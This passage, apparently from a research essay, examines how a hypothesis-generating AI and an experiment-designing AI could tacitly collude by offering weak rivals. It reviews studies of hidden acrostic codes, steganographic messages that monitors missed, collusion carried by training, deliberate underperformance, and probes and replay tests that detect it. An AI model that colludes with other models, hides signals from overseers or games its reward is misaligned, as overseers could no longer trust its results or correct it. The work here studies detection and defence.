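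These questions involve no conflict of interest, but a second game does. Two players divide discs on a board without communicating. If both assign a disc to the same player, that player receives the disc's value. If they disagree, each loses a fifth of that value. A language model matched against recorded human choices reached a combined payoff of about 61, compared with 51 for two people. This game is closer to a rival game with a shared bonus, because the players compete for the discs but both gain from agreeing. The result provides little evidence about a strictly zero-sum contest, where the generator has nothing to gain from agreement.

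### Isolated copies of one model

If the designer and the generator are copies of one model, they share all its habits. In *For Your Eyes Only*, Shirnin and Kudelya (2026) tested how well such copies coordinate without a prior arrangement. A sender received two words, one marked as the target, and wrote a description of each. A separate copy of the same model, the receiver, read both descriptions and had to name the target. They ran each pair twice, with each word as the target once, and counted a success only if the receiver was right both times, so random guessing would succeed in 25% of pairs.

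The sender here passes a message to the receiver, unlike two models choosing rivals in secret. The copies had to agree on the code without communicating. In one case, the first letters of a description spelled "TARGET", which works only if the receiver checks them.

The test covered 300 word pairs and seven models. In one condition, the sender could write anything, including "this is the target". In the other, its prompt included a warning that an independent reader would flag obvious signals. A small model, GPT-4o-mini, served as that reader. In the last column, every flagged attempt counts as a failure.

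| Model | Free to signal openly | Told to conceal the signal | Concealed, flagged attempts failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100.0% | 96.3% | 91.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 94.7% | 65.0% | 64.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 96.3% | 53.7% | 38.7% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 79.7% | 39.0% | 36.7% |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 96.7% | 39.0% | 36.7% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 98.3% | 24.0% | 23.3% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 69.0% | 8.7% | 4.7% |

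The high scores in the first column are unsurprising, since many senders named the target. In the last column, where the models had to be discreet, most did at best slightly better than chance. DeepSeek V4 Pro often used up its 2,500-token limit reconsidering its strategy and never finished the descriptions. Gemini 3.1 Pro is the exception, and its result suggests that a strong model can settle on the same unobvious code as its own copy. Shirnin and Kudelya acknowledge that some readers would class an acrostic as an open signal, so even the last column doesn't measure concealment cleanly.

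They also paired senders and receivers from different families, using Gemini 3.1 Pro, gpt-oss-120b and Qwen 3.6 Plus. Success ranged from 40% when gpt-oss read Qwen's descriptions to 83% when Gemini read gpt-oss's. Every pairing beat chance, so part of the code carried over between developers. They used only 30 word pairs, chosen because all three models had already succeeded on them with their own copies. This fixed the same-model score at 100%, which makes the comparison with same-model pairs less informative than it looks. On the full set, gpt-oss and Qwen had understood their own copies less than 40% of the time.

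The experiment probably overstates how much coordination would occur in a discovery system. The researchers told both copies about the game in their prompts and asked them to coordinate. They also set the sampling temperature to zero, which makes a model's answers as repeatable as possible. A rival generator with no such instruction may never look for a code.

### How joint training locks in a poor convention

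Models can also acquire a shared habit by training together. *Understanding Interlocking Dynamics of Cooperative Rationalization* (2021) analyses how this happens in the selector and predictor networks of cooperative rationalisation. Suppose each text has two sentences, A and B, and A is more informative about the label. The selector should learn to pick A. But if it happens to start by picking B, the predictor learns to predict the label from B and never learns to use A. Switching to A would then cause more errors, so the selector keeps picking B, and the predictor gets more practice with B.

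The paper calls this *interlocking* and illustrates it with a payoff table. Both networks receive the same payoff, so each cell needs only one number.

| | Predictor specialises in A | Predictor specialises in B |
|---|---|---|
| Selector picks A | −1 | −10 |
| Selector picks B | −20 | −2 |

The top-left cell is best for both networks, but it and the bottom-right cell are both Nash equilibria. From the bottom-right cell, the selector's payoff would fall from −2 to −10 if it switched alone, and the predictor's would fall to −20 if it did the same. They can improve on that cell only by switching together.

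Gradual change doesn't help either. Let p be the share of texts for which the selector picks A. A predictor specialised in B has an average loss of 2 + 8p, and one specialised in A has an average loss of 20 − 19p. If the better specialist is used at each p, the loss rises from 2 at p = 0 to about 7.3 at p = 2/3, then falls to 1 at p = 1. Training that follows the reward in small steps will therefore stay at p = 0. The 2021 analysis proves more generally that the loss, with the predictor always at its best, is a concave function of the selector's choices. A concave function has no dips in the middle of its range, so training tends to end at an extreme, which can be the wrong one.

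The same thing could happen in the parabola game if a builder pooled the two models' rewards, leaving only a bonus for reaching D = 3/4. Suppose each model commits to its choice without seeing the other's, and the generator happens to offer y = 0 most often early in training. The designer then learns to measure at the ends. When the generator tries y = 1/2 or y = 1, the score is 1/4 or 0, so neither model gets the bonus and training pushes the generator back to y = 0. If the generator had started with y = 1, the pair would have settled on y = 1 and measuring at the centre. Neither model has to plan anything or know that the other exists.

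Interlocking depends on the common payoff. If the generator's only reward were −D, it would abandon the convention for the same reason it would break an agreement based on a shared coin.

The remedy in the 2021 analysis is a second predictor that receives all the sentences, weighted by importance, instead of only the selected one. The selector is then trained to support both predictors and to keep their predictions close together. In tests on two artificial and two real datasets, this greatly reduced interlocking, and the selected text agreed better with human judgement. A builder of a discovery system could similarly train the designer on rivals from many sources, so that its performance doesn't depend on one generator. This would help if the only problem were that the pair had never trained with strong rivals, but not if the bonus itself led to higher rewards for weak ones.

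### When neither model knows a better rival

Both models may settle on a weak rival hypothesis because neither can generate a stronger one. They probably learned from much the same scientific literature, and a hypothesis that rarely appears there will be hard for either to produce.

The best evidence for such a gap comes from a survey of scientists by Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026), *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*. They collected 121,640 recent preprints in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science, and used a model to extract each preprint's research question and background, with safeguards against revealing its authors' own hypotheses. They then asked 26 language models to propose hypotheses from that material, and invited the preprints' authors to rate five each for novelty, feasibility, likelihood of being true and their own willingness to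 pursue them. 6,749 scientists supplied 25,139 sets of ratings.

A separate program searched the proposals for null hypotheses, meaning explicit claims of no effect, no difference or no relationship. Scientists' own papers contained few of them, but all 26 models, including two research agents, proposed them even less often. Live web access did not close the gap. Bao and colleagues suggest that the models inherit a bias from the literature, because scientists often leave negative results unpublished.

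This finding casts some doubt on "no effect" as a focal rival. If models seldom propose it unprompted, they are unlikely to coordinate on it when each has to come up with a rival from scratch. But the prompt asked for "relevant, publishable, novel, and feasible" hypotheses, which discourages null claims, and it did not ask for rivals to a stated hypothesis. A model given the hypothesis that a drug lowers blood pressure and asked for an alternative may well start with the claim that the drug has no effect.

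The wording of a request could affect whether the models agree on a weak rival. One of the Nottingham questions that Aharon and colleagues used offered champagne, chocolate, money, a trophy or nothing as the prize. Models asked to match a partner usually chose chocolate, while people chose money. When the prompt recommended choosing the option most unlike the others, the models most often chose "win nothing". "No effect" might stand out in the same way on a list of candidate rivals, but models given an open request for ideas might never suggest it.

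"No effect" can also be a strong rival. In the parabola game, the claim that x has no effect on y covers every flat line, including the strongest rival, y = 1/2, as well as the strawmen y = 0 and y = 1. The claim that a drug does nothing is easy to separate from a thirty-point fall in blood pressure but hard to separate from a two-point fall. A generator whose candidates never include null hypotheses will therefore sometimes miss a strong rival, whatever its reward.

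For open-ended requests, the first idea that several models share may be a better candidate for a focal rival. In Bao and colleagues' data, models that answer without a separate reasoning stage proposed very similar hypotheses for the same paper, while reasoning models' hypotheses varied more. The researchers found no sign that models from the same company agreed more closely than others. The multiple-choice experiment did find a family effect, and the results perhaps differ because its models chose from a short list instead of writing their own ideas. Bao and colleagues' result also suggests that two models from separate developers may still overlook the same hypotheses.

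A model acting as judge would not reliably detect the missing rival. Bao and colleagues tried three such judges, and none gave ratings that correlated with the scientists' ratings above 0.35 on any measure, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The scientists were more willing to pursue ideas that resembled those in their own papers, even after the researchers controlled for the ideas' rated quality, so a human reviewer may also overlook an unfamiliar rival.

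### The motives that make a habit collusive

A shared habit counts as collusion only if the generator can produce a stronger rival but prefers the weak one, for instance because the two models share a bonus. When both models commit in secret, the generator must also expect the designer to be ready for the weak rival.

The designer's ordinary aim of a high D is enough to make it prepare for the rival it thinks most likely. If it exploits the habits of a generator that is doing its best, the experiment is still uninformative, but the two models are not colluding.

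Conventions that arise from joint training are harder to classify because the models might not represent each other's choices. If the generator can still produce y = 1/2 but avoids it because producing it earned less reward in training, the convention fits the definition of tacit collusion, since the weak rival serves the aim that the generator acquired in training. If the generator never learned to produce y = 1/2, it is incompetent rather than colluding.

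## How to tell collusion from a rival generator that is merely poor

A weak rival hypothesis and a high score can result from either collusion or a poor generator, and the log of a single round looks the same in both cases. An investigator can first measure how much of the score depended on the rival being weak. If much of it did, changing the generator's partner and reward separately can show whether the generator was able to produce better rivals.

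### The shortfall

The *shortfall* of a round is the experiment's score against the proposed rival minus its score against the strongest admissible rival that someone finds independently. If ξ is the experiment and r is the proposed rival, then

shortfall = D(ξ, r) − [ min over admissible r′ of D(ξ, r′) ]

In the parabola game, an experiment at x = −1 and x = 1 scores 1 against y = 0 and 0 against y = 1. If the generator offers y = 0, the shortfall is 1, and the designer's whole score comes from the choice of rival. The balanced experiment scores 1/2 against y = 0, and its lowest score against any line is 1/4, so its shortfall against the same rival is 1/4. If the generator offers y = 1/2 instead, the balanced experiment has no shortfall.

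A high D alone doesn't show that the rival was weak. Once an exact measurement at x = 0 has returned 0, the line y = 0 is the strongest admissible rival. The ends-only experiment then has no shortfall against it, although the logged rival, experiment and score are the same as before. A low D is more informative. D can't be negative for any rival, so the shortfall can't exceed the round's score, and a round that scored 0.05 gained at most 0.05 from a weak rival.

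The designer can also cause a shortfall. If the generator offers y = 1/2 and the designer measures only at the ends, the experiment scores 1/4 against that line and 0 against y = 1, so the shortfall is 1/4 even though the generator played perfectly. To assess the generator separately, an investigator can take the highest score that any experiment could get against its rival and subtract the value of the game. The result is 3/4 for y = 0 and 0 for y = 1/2. Calculating this requires solving the whole game, whereas estimating a shortfall only requires searching for rivals to one experiment.

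*Colosseum* (2026), a framework for auditing language-model agents that coordinate through message boards, uses a related measure. It states the group's intended objective and measures *regret*, the amount by which the agents' decisions fall short of it. It avoids long chains of decisions, because regret in those could come from learning or delayed effects instead of a coalition. It also analyses messages together with actions, since either can mislead alone. A discovery system is harder to audit this way because nobody knows the best attainable result in advance. Regret also has the same limitation as shortfall, since incompetent agents produce both.

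### Searching for the missing rival

The T-optimal algorithm can calculate the strongest rival when the rivals are formulas, but the investigator has to estimate it when they are written in words. Several sources can be used for that estimate.

For comparison, the investigator can show the finished experiment to generators that have never worked with the designer and have no share in any bonus, and reward each for finding an admissible rival with a low D. Their task is easier than the original generator's because they know which experiment they have to defeat. If the original generator did only slightly worse, the difference may therefore reflect hindsight. The new generators may also share the original's gaps in knowledge, as Bao and colleagues' survey suggests.

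Human experts can fill some of those gaps, especially if they come from competing schools of thought. They are slow and expensive, so an investigator would probably use them on a random sample of rounds and on the rounds with the most influential results. Sampling only the rounds with suspicious scores would make the generator look worse than it is.

The investigator can also plant tasks for which a strong rival is already known, such as an invented physical law with a specific competing formula. An invented law is safer than a famous scientific dispute, which the generator may remember from its training data. A generator that usually finds the strong rival on planted tasks is unlikely to be incompetent at similar ordinary ones. The planted tasks must look ordinary, however, because a generator that recognises them could behave honestly on them and collude on the rest.

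All these searches give a lower bound on the true shortfall. The strongest admissible rival has the lowest score, so subtracting the score of whichever admissible rival the search finds never overstates the shortfall. If the search in the ends-only round finds y = 1/2 but misses y = 1, the estimate is 3/4 instead of 1. If it finds nothing better than y = 0, the estimate is 0. A large estimate is therefore good evidence of a weak rival, but an estimate of zero may only mean that the search was poor.

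The lower bound fails if the investigator counts an inadmissible rival. The near-copy y = 0.99x², for example, brings almost any score close to 0. Noise can also inflate the estimate. Suppose twenty rivals all have a true score of 0.5, and the simulations that score them have random errors with a standard deviation of 0.1. The lowest measured score will average about 0.31, an apparent shortfall of 0.19 where none exists. Scoring the selected rival again on fresh simulations removes this bias.

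### Changing the partner and the reward

A large shortfall doesn't show whether the generator could have offered a stronger rival, or why it didn't. No published study has tested this in a rival generator, but the necessary experiments are simple to describe.

In a *partner swap*, the investigator gives the generator the same hypotheses and data but pairs it with designers it has never trained or worked with. A variant keeps the usual designer but hides its identity by removing its name, past messages and characteristic wording. In a *reward swap*, the investigator keeps the pair together and switches between a shared reward and a strictly zero-sum one. The table gives the change in shortfall expected under each cause of weak rivals.

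| Cause of the weak rivals | Unfamiliar designer | Usual designer, identity hidden | Zero-sum reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| The generator knows no better rival | No change | No change | No change |
| It offers open strawmen to earn a shared bonus | Little change | Little change | Falls |
| It relies on a code or habit private to the pair | Falls | Falls if it waits for a partner it recognises | Falls |
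| It relies on a rival that many models find obvious | Falls only if the new designer has other habits | Little change | Falls |

The partner swap can miss the simplest kind of collusion, because a generator that openly offers y = 0 doesn't need a particular partner. The investigator also has to keep the reward the same during the swap. If the new pairs no longer receive the bonus, the shortfall could shrink because the bonus is missing rather than because the partner is new.

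Consider an illustrative case with 100 trials in each condition. The mean shortfall is 0.40 with the usual designer and 0.15 with outsiders, and the standard deviation is 0.3 in both conditions. The standard error of the difference is

√(0.3²/100 + 0.3²/100) ≈ 0.04

The difference of 0.25 is about six standard errors, with a 95% interval from 0.17 to 0.33, so chance is a very unlikely explanation. This calculation assumes the trials are independent. If the 100 trials in each condition were ten nearly identical rounds on each of ten hypotheses, each condition would effectively have only ten observations. The standard error would then be about 0.13, and the interval would barely include zero.

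Even with independent trials, the shortfall could have several explanations. For example, the usual designer might choose riskier experiments than the outsiders do, which would raise the shortfall even if the rivals were identical. The investigator can check this by giving every designer the same set of rivals, or by comparing how strong the rivals are.

The generator may also have adapted to its partner's style. After long practice with one designer, it might respond to that designer's summaries with a familiar type of rival, but consider more alternatives when the wording is unfamiliar. Rewriting every designer's text in a common format would test this. If the shortfall then shrinks, however, the result also fits a generator that colludes only when it recognises its partner. Another possibility is that the two models learned a poor convention in joint training.

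The partner swap doesn't explain the remaining shortfall of 0.15 either. That shortfall could come from the generator's incompetence, the searchers' hindsight, or strawmen that the generator offers to every partner.

A reward swap helps narrow down these explanations. If the shortfall with the usual designer drops from 0.40 to 0.15 as soon as the reward becomes zero-sum, the generator was evidently able to offer better rivals, and the shared reward was at least part of the reason it didn't. This is much stronger evidence of collusion than the partner swap alone.

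If the shortfall stays at 0.40, the generator may still be colluding out of habit. Cahyono's reviewing agents often kept colluding after the reward stopped, unless he also wiped their memories. An investigator should therefore run the reward swap both with and without the models' past records.

Wiping the records doesn't remove a habit trained into the weights. Further training under a zero-sum reward might remove it, but might also teach the generator to find rival hypotheses it could not have found before. An improvement immediately after a prompt change is therefore better evidence of withheld ability than one that appears after thousands of training steps.

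### Looking for a code in the record

If the shortfall appears only with one partner, the two models may share a code. Analysing the existing logs is the most convenient way to look for one, and may be the only way when different companies run the two models. *Steganalysis of Adaptive Covert Collusion in Tool-Using Agent Populations* (Ghanem, 2026) proposes a detector for a monitor that sees messages, tool use and timing, but not the models' weights or private prompts.

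The detector combines five kinds of evidence. It estimates how strongly agents' outputs predict the outcome across many runs, and tests whether the results change when the agents' identities are shuffled. It also looks for unusual word patterns, regularities in timing, and unusual sequences of tool calls. The investigator sets the alarm threshold using runs known to be honest, so that at most a chosen share of them, such as 1%, trigger it. In the planned tests, an adversary rewrites its code after each round to avoid the current detector.

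Ghanem labels all the figures in the results tables as illustrative placeholders, so the August 2026 paper provides no measured detection or false-alarm rates. It does derive a limit on any detector that only observes. If α is the false-alarm rate, the share of colluding runs that such a detector can catch is at most

α + √(ε/2)

Here ε is the relative entropy between honest and colluding records, which measures how much they differ statistically. With α = 0.01 and ε = 0.005, no detector can catch more than 6% of colluding runs. Over 100 independent rounds, ε adds up to 0.5 and the limit rises to 51%. Longer records therefore allow better detection, though the formula doesn't guarantee that a detector will reach the limit.

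Ghanem also observes that a regret-based audit such as *Colosseum* works best when coordination visibly distorts outcomes, and less well when a faint signal leaves them mostly unchanged. This weakness matters less in the rival game, because a signal that causes no shortfall has not made the experiment look better than it is.

The limit applies to a passive monitor. An investigator who can rerun the designer can alter a message and see how the designer's behaviour changes.

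### Partner-Outsider Positive Listening

Denamganaï (2026), in *Detecting Covert Collusion between AI Agents through Partner-Outsider Positive Listening*, builds a test on this idea. If a message contains a code in its wording, the intended partner should react when someone rewords it, even if the meaning stays the same. An outsider that doesn't know the code should not react. The test, published in October 2026 and abbreviated PoPLi, has five steps:

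1. Take a prompt from the log that the partner received, including the speaker's message.
2. Have another model paraphrase the message, keeping its meaning and changing its wording.
3. Replay both versions of the prompt to fresh copies of the partner's model several times, and record the actions they choose.
4. Repeat the replay with an outsider, a fresh copy of the same model that gets the same role and public history but not the partner's private instructions, memory or notes.
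5. Measure how much the paraphrase changed each one's actions, and subtract the outsider's result from the partner's.

The measure of change is the total variation distance. If p(a) and q(a) are the shares of replies that choose action a under the two versions, the distance is

TV(p, q) = ½ × sum over a of |p(a) − q(a)|

It is 0 when the two sets of replies are identical and 1 when they have no action in common. Averaged over the sampled messages,

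PoPLi = TV for the partner − TV for the outsider

Small samples of replies differ by chance, so Denamganaï also replays the original message twice and subtracts the distance between the two sets of replies from each listener's result.

In the parabola game, suppose both models commit in secret, but the designer first reads a short summary whose first letter signals where to measure. The designer measures at the ends in all five replies to the original summary and in one of five replies to the paraphrase, which gives a distance of 0.8. A second set of replies to the original differs from the first by 0.2, and subtracting this gives a corrected result of 0.6. If the outsider's corrected result is 0, PoPLi is 0.6.

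Denamganaï tested the method in a simulated market where three sellers and three buyers, all running on DeepSeek v4-flash, traded for ten hours. Each seller could send the others one message an hour. In the condition with a code, two sellers had private instructions that a message starting with S meant "hold your price" and one starting with L meant "lower it". A script wrote the first seller's messages so that the opening letter had no connection with the message's ordinary meaning.

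There were five market conditions, with ten markets in each. The table divides the last condition into hours when the stated intention agreed with the code and hours when it contradicted the code. It also gives the results of two monitors based on Claude Haiku 5.5, which judged whether the market contained collusion. One monitor read only the first seller's messages and the other read every seller's.

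| Market condition | PoPLi (95% interval) | Markets flagged from one seller's messages | Markets flagged from all sellers' messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| No collusion | −0.02 (−0.09 to 0.04) | 0 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Joint reward, neutral messages | −0.01 (−0.13 to 0.10) | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Joint reward, openly stated intention | −0.10 (−0.22 to 0.00) | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Joint reward and code | 0.59 (0.41 to 0.75) | 0 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
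| Code and stated intention, agreeing | 0.48 (0.32 to 0.64) | 0 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Code and stated intention, disagreeing | 0.53 (0.30 to 0.74) | (same markets) | (same markets) |

PoPLi was large wherever there was a code and close to zero elsewhere. The monitor that read one seller's messages never raised an alarm. The other monitor flagged nine of the ten honest markets because the sellers with unscripted messages talked openly about minimum prices. It flagged fewer markets with the code than without it, and never identified the two colluding sellers.

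A PoPLi of zero would mean little if the outsider ignored the messages. In the markets with an openly stated intention, the outsider's actions did vary slightly with what the seller said, while PoPLi stayed near zero. When an unchanged prompt was replayed, the most common reply matched the logged action in 84% of sampled turns in the earlier markets and 92% in the later ones, so the replays were a reasonable substitute for the original runs.

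The conditions favoured the test because the colluders followed a code from their instructions, the paraphrase reliably destroyed it, and neither seller knew about the test. Denamganaï acknowledges that the experiment doesn't show whether a model would invent such a code. The method also edits only the latest message, so it would miss a code that the partner had already received.

PoPLi cannot detect collusion that works through incentives alone, as the market with a joint reward and neutral messages shows. This is a serious gap for a rival generator. If the generator openly proposes y = 0 to earn a bonus, the designer and the outsider both measure at the ends under either wording, so PoPLi is zero.

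Codes carried by meaning, such as offering the line y = 0.49 or y = 0.51 to announce the next sealed rival, also escape it. An investigator could instead swap the two lines and compare how the partner and an outsider change their next experiment. Because the lines are so similar, a large change by the partner alone would be suspicious. Nobody has tested this version.

If a code comes naturally to every copy of a model, an outsider from the same model might decode it, as copies of Gemini 3.1 Pro often did in Shirnin and Kudelya's experiment. This would reduce PoPLi even though the code was working. Denamganaï suggests adding an outsider from another developer, which would help with shared conventions but could also introduce unrelated differences in how the two models respond to wording.

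### The steganographic gap

Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues (2026), in *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring*, compare an insider with an outsider in a different way. They measure how much a message helps each of them perform a task that the investigator has chosen. The *Receiver* may know the code. The *Sentinel* is a trusted model of similar ability that does not. For each one, the usable information in a message is its best performance with the message minus its best performance without it. The *steganographic gap* is

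gap = Receiver's gain − Sentinel's gain

Dividing the gap by the Receiver's gain normalises it to a maximum of 1. A value of 1 means the message helped only the Receiver, and 0 means it helped both equally. The value can be negative if the Sentinel gains more.

Anwar and colleagues trained models to track a series of coin flips while replacing "heads" and "tails" with code words. For the model with the larger set of code words, reading its own reasoning raised accuracy by 52 percentage points. A Sentinel trained on the same task without code words gained about 4 points from the same text, which gives a normalised gap of 0.92. A Sentinel with half the code words gained 37 points, and the gap fell to 0.29. When the Receiver and the Sentinel were the same model, the gap was close to zero.

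This method can detect a code that survives paraphrasing, but only with the right task. In another test, the researchers scrambled the letters of the reasoning and left the numbers intact. The gap stayed near zero when the task was to answer mathematical questions, because the numbers were enough to answer them. It rose sharply when the task was to find remarks about being evaluated. For a rival hypothesis with a concealed flaw, a suitable task might be to name the group of patients in which its mechanism fails. A task about the rival's general plausibility could give a gap of zero despite the hidden signal.

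If prompting doesn't bring out the Sentinel's full ability, the message will seem to contain information that only the Receiver can use, which causes a false alarm. Anwar and colleagues recommend comparing several Sentinels, because a gap between Receiver and Sentinel that persists with very capable Sentinels is harder to explain by lack of skill. A Receiver that deliberately performs badly on the investigator's task can cause the opposite error, a missed detection. The main experiments measure the size of the gap, not the false-alarm rate at a fixed threshold.

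An openly readable signal produces no gap between trained and untrained models. The researchers trained a model to write loan summaries with a negative tone for some nationalities and a positive tone for others. The untrained model predicted the loan decision from the tone as accurately as the trained one (about 88%), so the signal was not steganographic by their definition. Similarly, an obvious strawman would help every competent designer.

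Denamganaï points out that the steganographic gap measures whether a model can decode a message, which it may be able to do without using the information it contains. PoPLi instead measures whether the wording changes what the partner does. Anwar and colleagues have tested the gap only on a model reading its own reasoning or summaries, not on two separate agents.

### Probes of the models' internal activity

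An investigator with access to both models' weights can use probes to look for signs of collusion. A *probe* is a small classifier that reads a model's *activations*, the numbers it computes while processing text. In *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability*, Rose, Cullen and colleagues (2026) trained probes on simulated committees in which some agents were told to collude. They combined the probe scores for each agent into one score for the group, and introduced a set of tests, NARCBench, to check whether the probes worked in other settings.

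In one of these settings, agents playing blackjack used public signals to share information about the cards. For each of four open-weight models, the best way of combining the scores reached an AUROC of 0.99 to 1.00. AUROC is the probability that a random colluding run scores higher than a random honest one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A Claude Sonnet monitor that read the transcripts and was given examples from the probes' training data caught 11 of 20 colluding runs. But no single way of combining the scores was best on every task, so an investigator who had to choose one in advance might get a lower AUROC.

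In NARCBench's tasks, the colluding agents were instructed to collude and the honest agents were not. Mohsin and Rahman (2026), in *What Do Collusion Probes Read?*, tested whether probes detect the decision to collude or only the instruction. They reused NARCBench's committee scenarios and added agents that received the instruction but refused to follow it. The NARCBench probe could not distinguish colluders from these refusers (AUROC 0.46).

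They also found that the timing of the test can inflate the results. A rule that only looked for votes for the colluders' preferred option reached an AUROC of 0.990 after the committee had voted, but caught nothing before the vote. A monitor of the rival game could have the same flaw if it treats a high D as evidence, so a fair test should score the monitor before anyone calculates D.

The table gives the results before the vote for 1,000 attempts at collusion and 1,900 other discussions, which included refusers and agents that coordinated honestly.

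| Monitor | AUROC | Attempts caught at 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| NARCBench probe | 0.76 | 7% |
| Same method, retrained on the new discussions | 0.78 | 6% |
| Mistral-Small-24B reading the public discussion | 0.67 | 25% |
| Probe trained with refusers as honest examples | 0.99 | 86% |
| Probe trained on agents' free choices | 0.91 | 45% |

The probe trained with refusers also mainly detected the instruction, despite looking best. When the researchers removed the instruction and private messages from the context, its AUROC for separating colluders from refusers fell from 1.00 to 0.61. For the probe in the last row, they gave every agent the same prompt and let each choose whether to collude. That probe still had an AUROC of 0.73 when they removed the instruction, which suggests it detects part of the decision itself.

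Mohsin and Rahman also trained a collusive goal into some agents' weights, without mentioning it in any prompt. The probe trained with refusers separated these agents from honest ones almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.995. But at the threshold meant to give 1% false alarms, it also flagged 21% of runs with an honestly trained model and 28% with the original model. The free-choice probe raised no false alarms in this test but caught only 14% of the colluding runs. A probe that ranks runs well may need its threshold reset on honest runs from the same setting before it is usable as an alarm.

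Nobody would instruct a rival generator to collude, so the most relevant results are those on collusion that arises from rewards. Rose and colleagues report that detection transfers only partially to such cases. Transcripts may not help, because the agents in one of their settings mentioned the coordination in just 2 of 229 colluding episodes. Mohsin and Rahman's probe did no better than chance on the agents that accepted each other's work without evidence, but a simple word-count classifier reached 0.89 because those agents discussed their behaviour openly.

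Training data for a probe in the rival game should include generators that know about a shared bonus and still offer strong rivals. Without them, the probe may only learn to detect that a generator knows about the bonus. The probe's alarms will also be less reliable when collusion is rare. If 1% of 10,000 rounds are collusive, and a probe catches 45% of those with a false-alarm rate of 1%, it will flag 45 collusive rounds and 99 honest ones, so fewer than a third of its alarms will be correct. Such a probe could help an investigator choose which rounds to follow up with a search for stronger rivals or a reward swap, but an alarm alone would be weak evidence that a generator is colluding.

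## Separate developers, several generators and isolated roles

None of these tests catches every kind of collusion, so builders also have reason to make it harder. They can use a designer and a generator from different developers, make several generators compete, or limit what the models see of each other's work.

### What separate developers change

A designer and a generator from different developers have different weights, so they don't share every habit as two copies of one model would. If they have never trained together, they have had no chance to develop a private code or lock in a poor convention. Neither developer has an obvious reason to train its model to help the other model.

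The buyer can undo these benefits by fine-tuning the two models together, which brings back joint training. It can also recreate the shared reward if its contracts pay both developers more for a decisive result.

The buyer can't remove all the common ground between the models. They learned from much of the same scientific literature and picked up the same public tricks, such as acrostics. Each can also reason about the other's interests. If a generator's instructions mention that a clear result will win more funding, it can infer that the designer is also aiming for one, even if another company built the designer. In Shirnin and Kudelya's word game, pairs of models from different developers beat chance even though the sender had no indication that another company's model would read its descriptions. A sender might do better if it were told which model would read them.

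Separation also makes collusion harder to investigate. Competing developers may refuse to share weights, which rules out probing both models, and each may hold only its own half of the record. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a framework for AI agents that work across organisations, recommends that the agreement between the organisations require them to share monitoring data.

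### Different models with similar mistakes

Mistakes on multiple-choice questions give a rough idea of how much models from different developers have in common. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models that both answered wrongly picked the same wrong option. Across 71 models on the public Helm leaderboard, they agreed 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had guessed randomly among the wrong options. Across 349 models on a Hugging Face leaderboard, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random guessing.

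In Kim and colleagues' regression on Helm, coming from the same company added only about 2 percentage points to this agreement. Two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed about 13 points more often than two average models. In the Hugging Face data, a shared company added about 7 points, a shared architecture about 8, and the same increase in accuracy about 5. A builder who buys the best model from each of two companies may therefore get less variety than expected.

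Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured similarity in a way that corrects for accuracy:

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Two models that each answer 90% of yes-or-no questions correctly would agree on 82% of them by chance. If they agree on 91%, they exceed chance by 9 of a possible 18 percentage points, so their similarity is 0.5. Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five bands by accuracy, compared each model with other developers' models in its band, and found that similarity rose with accuracy.

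Their results also matter for choosing a referee. Nine judge models marked other models' written answers without seeing the correct ones, and gave higher marks to models that resembled them. The correlation between marks and similarity averaged 0.84, and was still between 0.35 and 0.65 after the researchers controlled for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B judged 71% of the answers from a smaller model in the same family correct and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice version. If a language model decides which rival hypotheses are admissible, it should resemble neither the designer nor the generators, and models from different companies can still be similar.

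Both studies used multiple-choice questions and models that are now old. Open-ended ideas may vary more, and Bao and colleagues' survey found no sign that hypotheses from one company's models were especially alike. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) re-examined an influential claim that language models give nearly uniform answers to open-ended requests. Much of the measured similarity arose because the models were answering the same prompt. Some similarity remained, but better prompting reliably increased variety. Asking a generator for several kinds of mechanism might therefore help as much as switching to another developer's generator, though nobody has compared the two.

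### Habits that pass through training data

A builder may train one model on text that the other wrote, for example by fine-tuning the designer on transcripts of past projects. This can transfer habits that no reader would notice in the text. In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues described *subliminal learning*, in which a teacher model with a preference, such as for owls, writes sequences of numbers, and a student model trained on those numbers also tends to name the owl as its favourite animal. They found that the effect largely requires the two models to share a base model, the pretrained network that developers turn into a finished product.

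Later work supports this finding with qualifications. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) trained two student models on a million sequences of numbers from a Qwen model prompted to love cats. The student built on the same Qwen model named the cat in 57% to 80% of its answers, depending on the training settings. The Llama student did so in a few percent of its answers, up from none in 1,000 before training.

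In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) separated the things a teacher and a student can share. They counted a run as a transfer if the student favoured the teacher's animal more than every control student did. The table gives results for small Pythia models and, in the last row, for pairs of Pythia and OLMo models.

| Teacher and student | Runs with transfer | Median rise in those runs |
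|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, different order of training data | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights and order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different architecture | 14% | 2.5 points |

Separation protected much less when the student learned from the teacher's probabilities for every possible next word instead of from finished text. The preference then passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairs. In 13 of the 30, the student picked up more of the preference from that teacher than from one built on the student's own base model. A builder can avoid this by never training one role on the other's probabilities.

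More complicated traits may transfer less easily between base models. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a student whose base model differed from its teacher's counted letters with 9.5% accuracy, compared with 9.3% for a control student, so it learned practically nothing. Nobody has tested whether a tendency to propose weak rivals can pass between models in this way.

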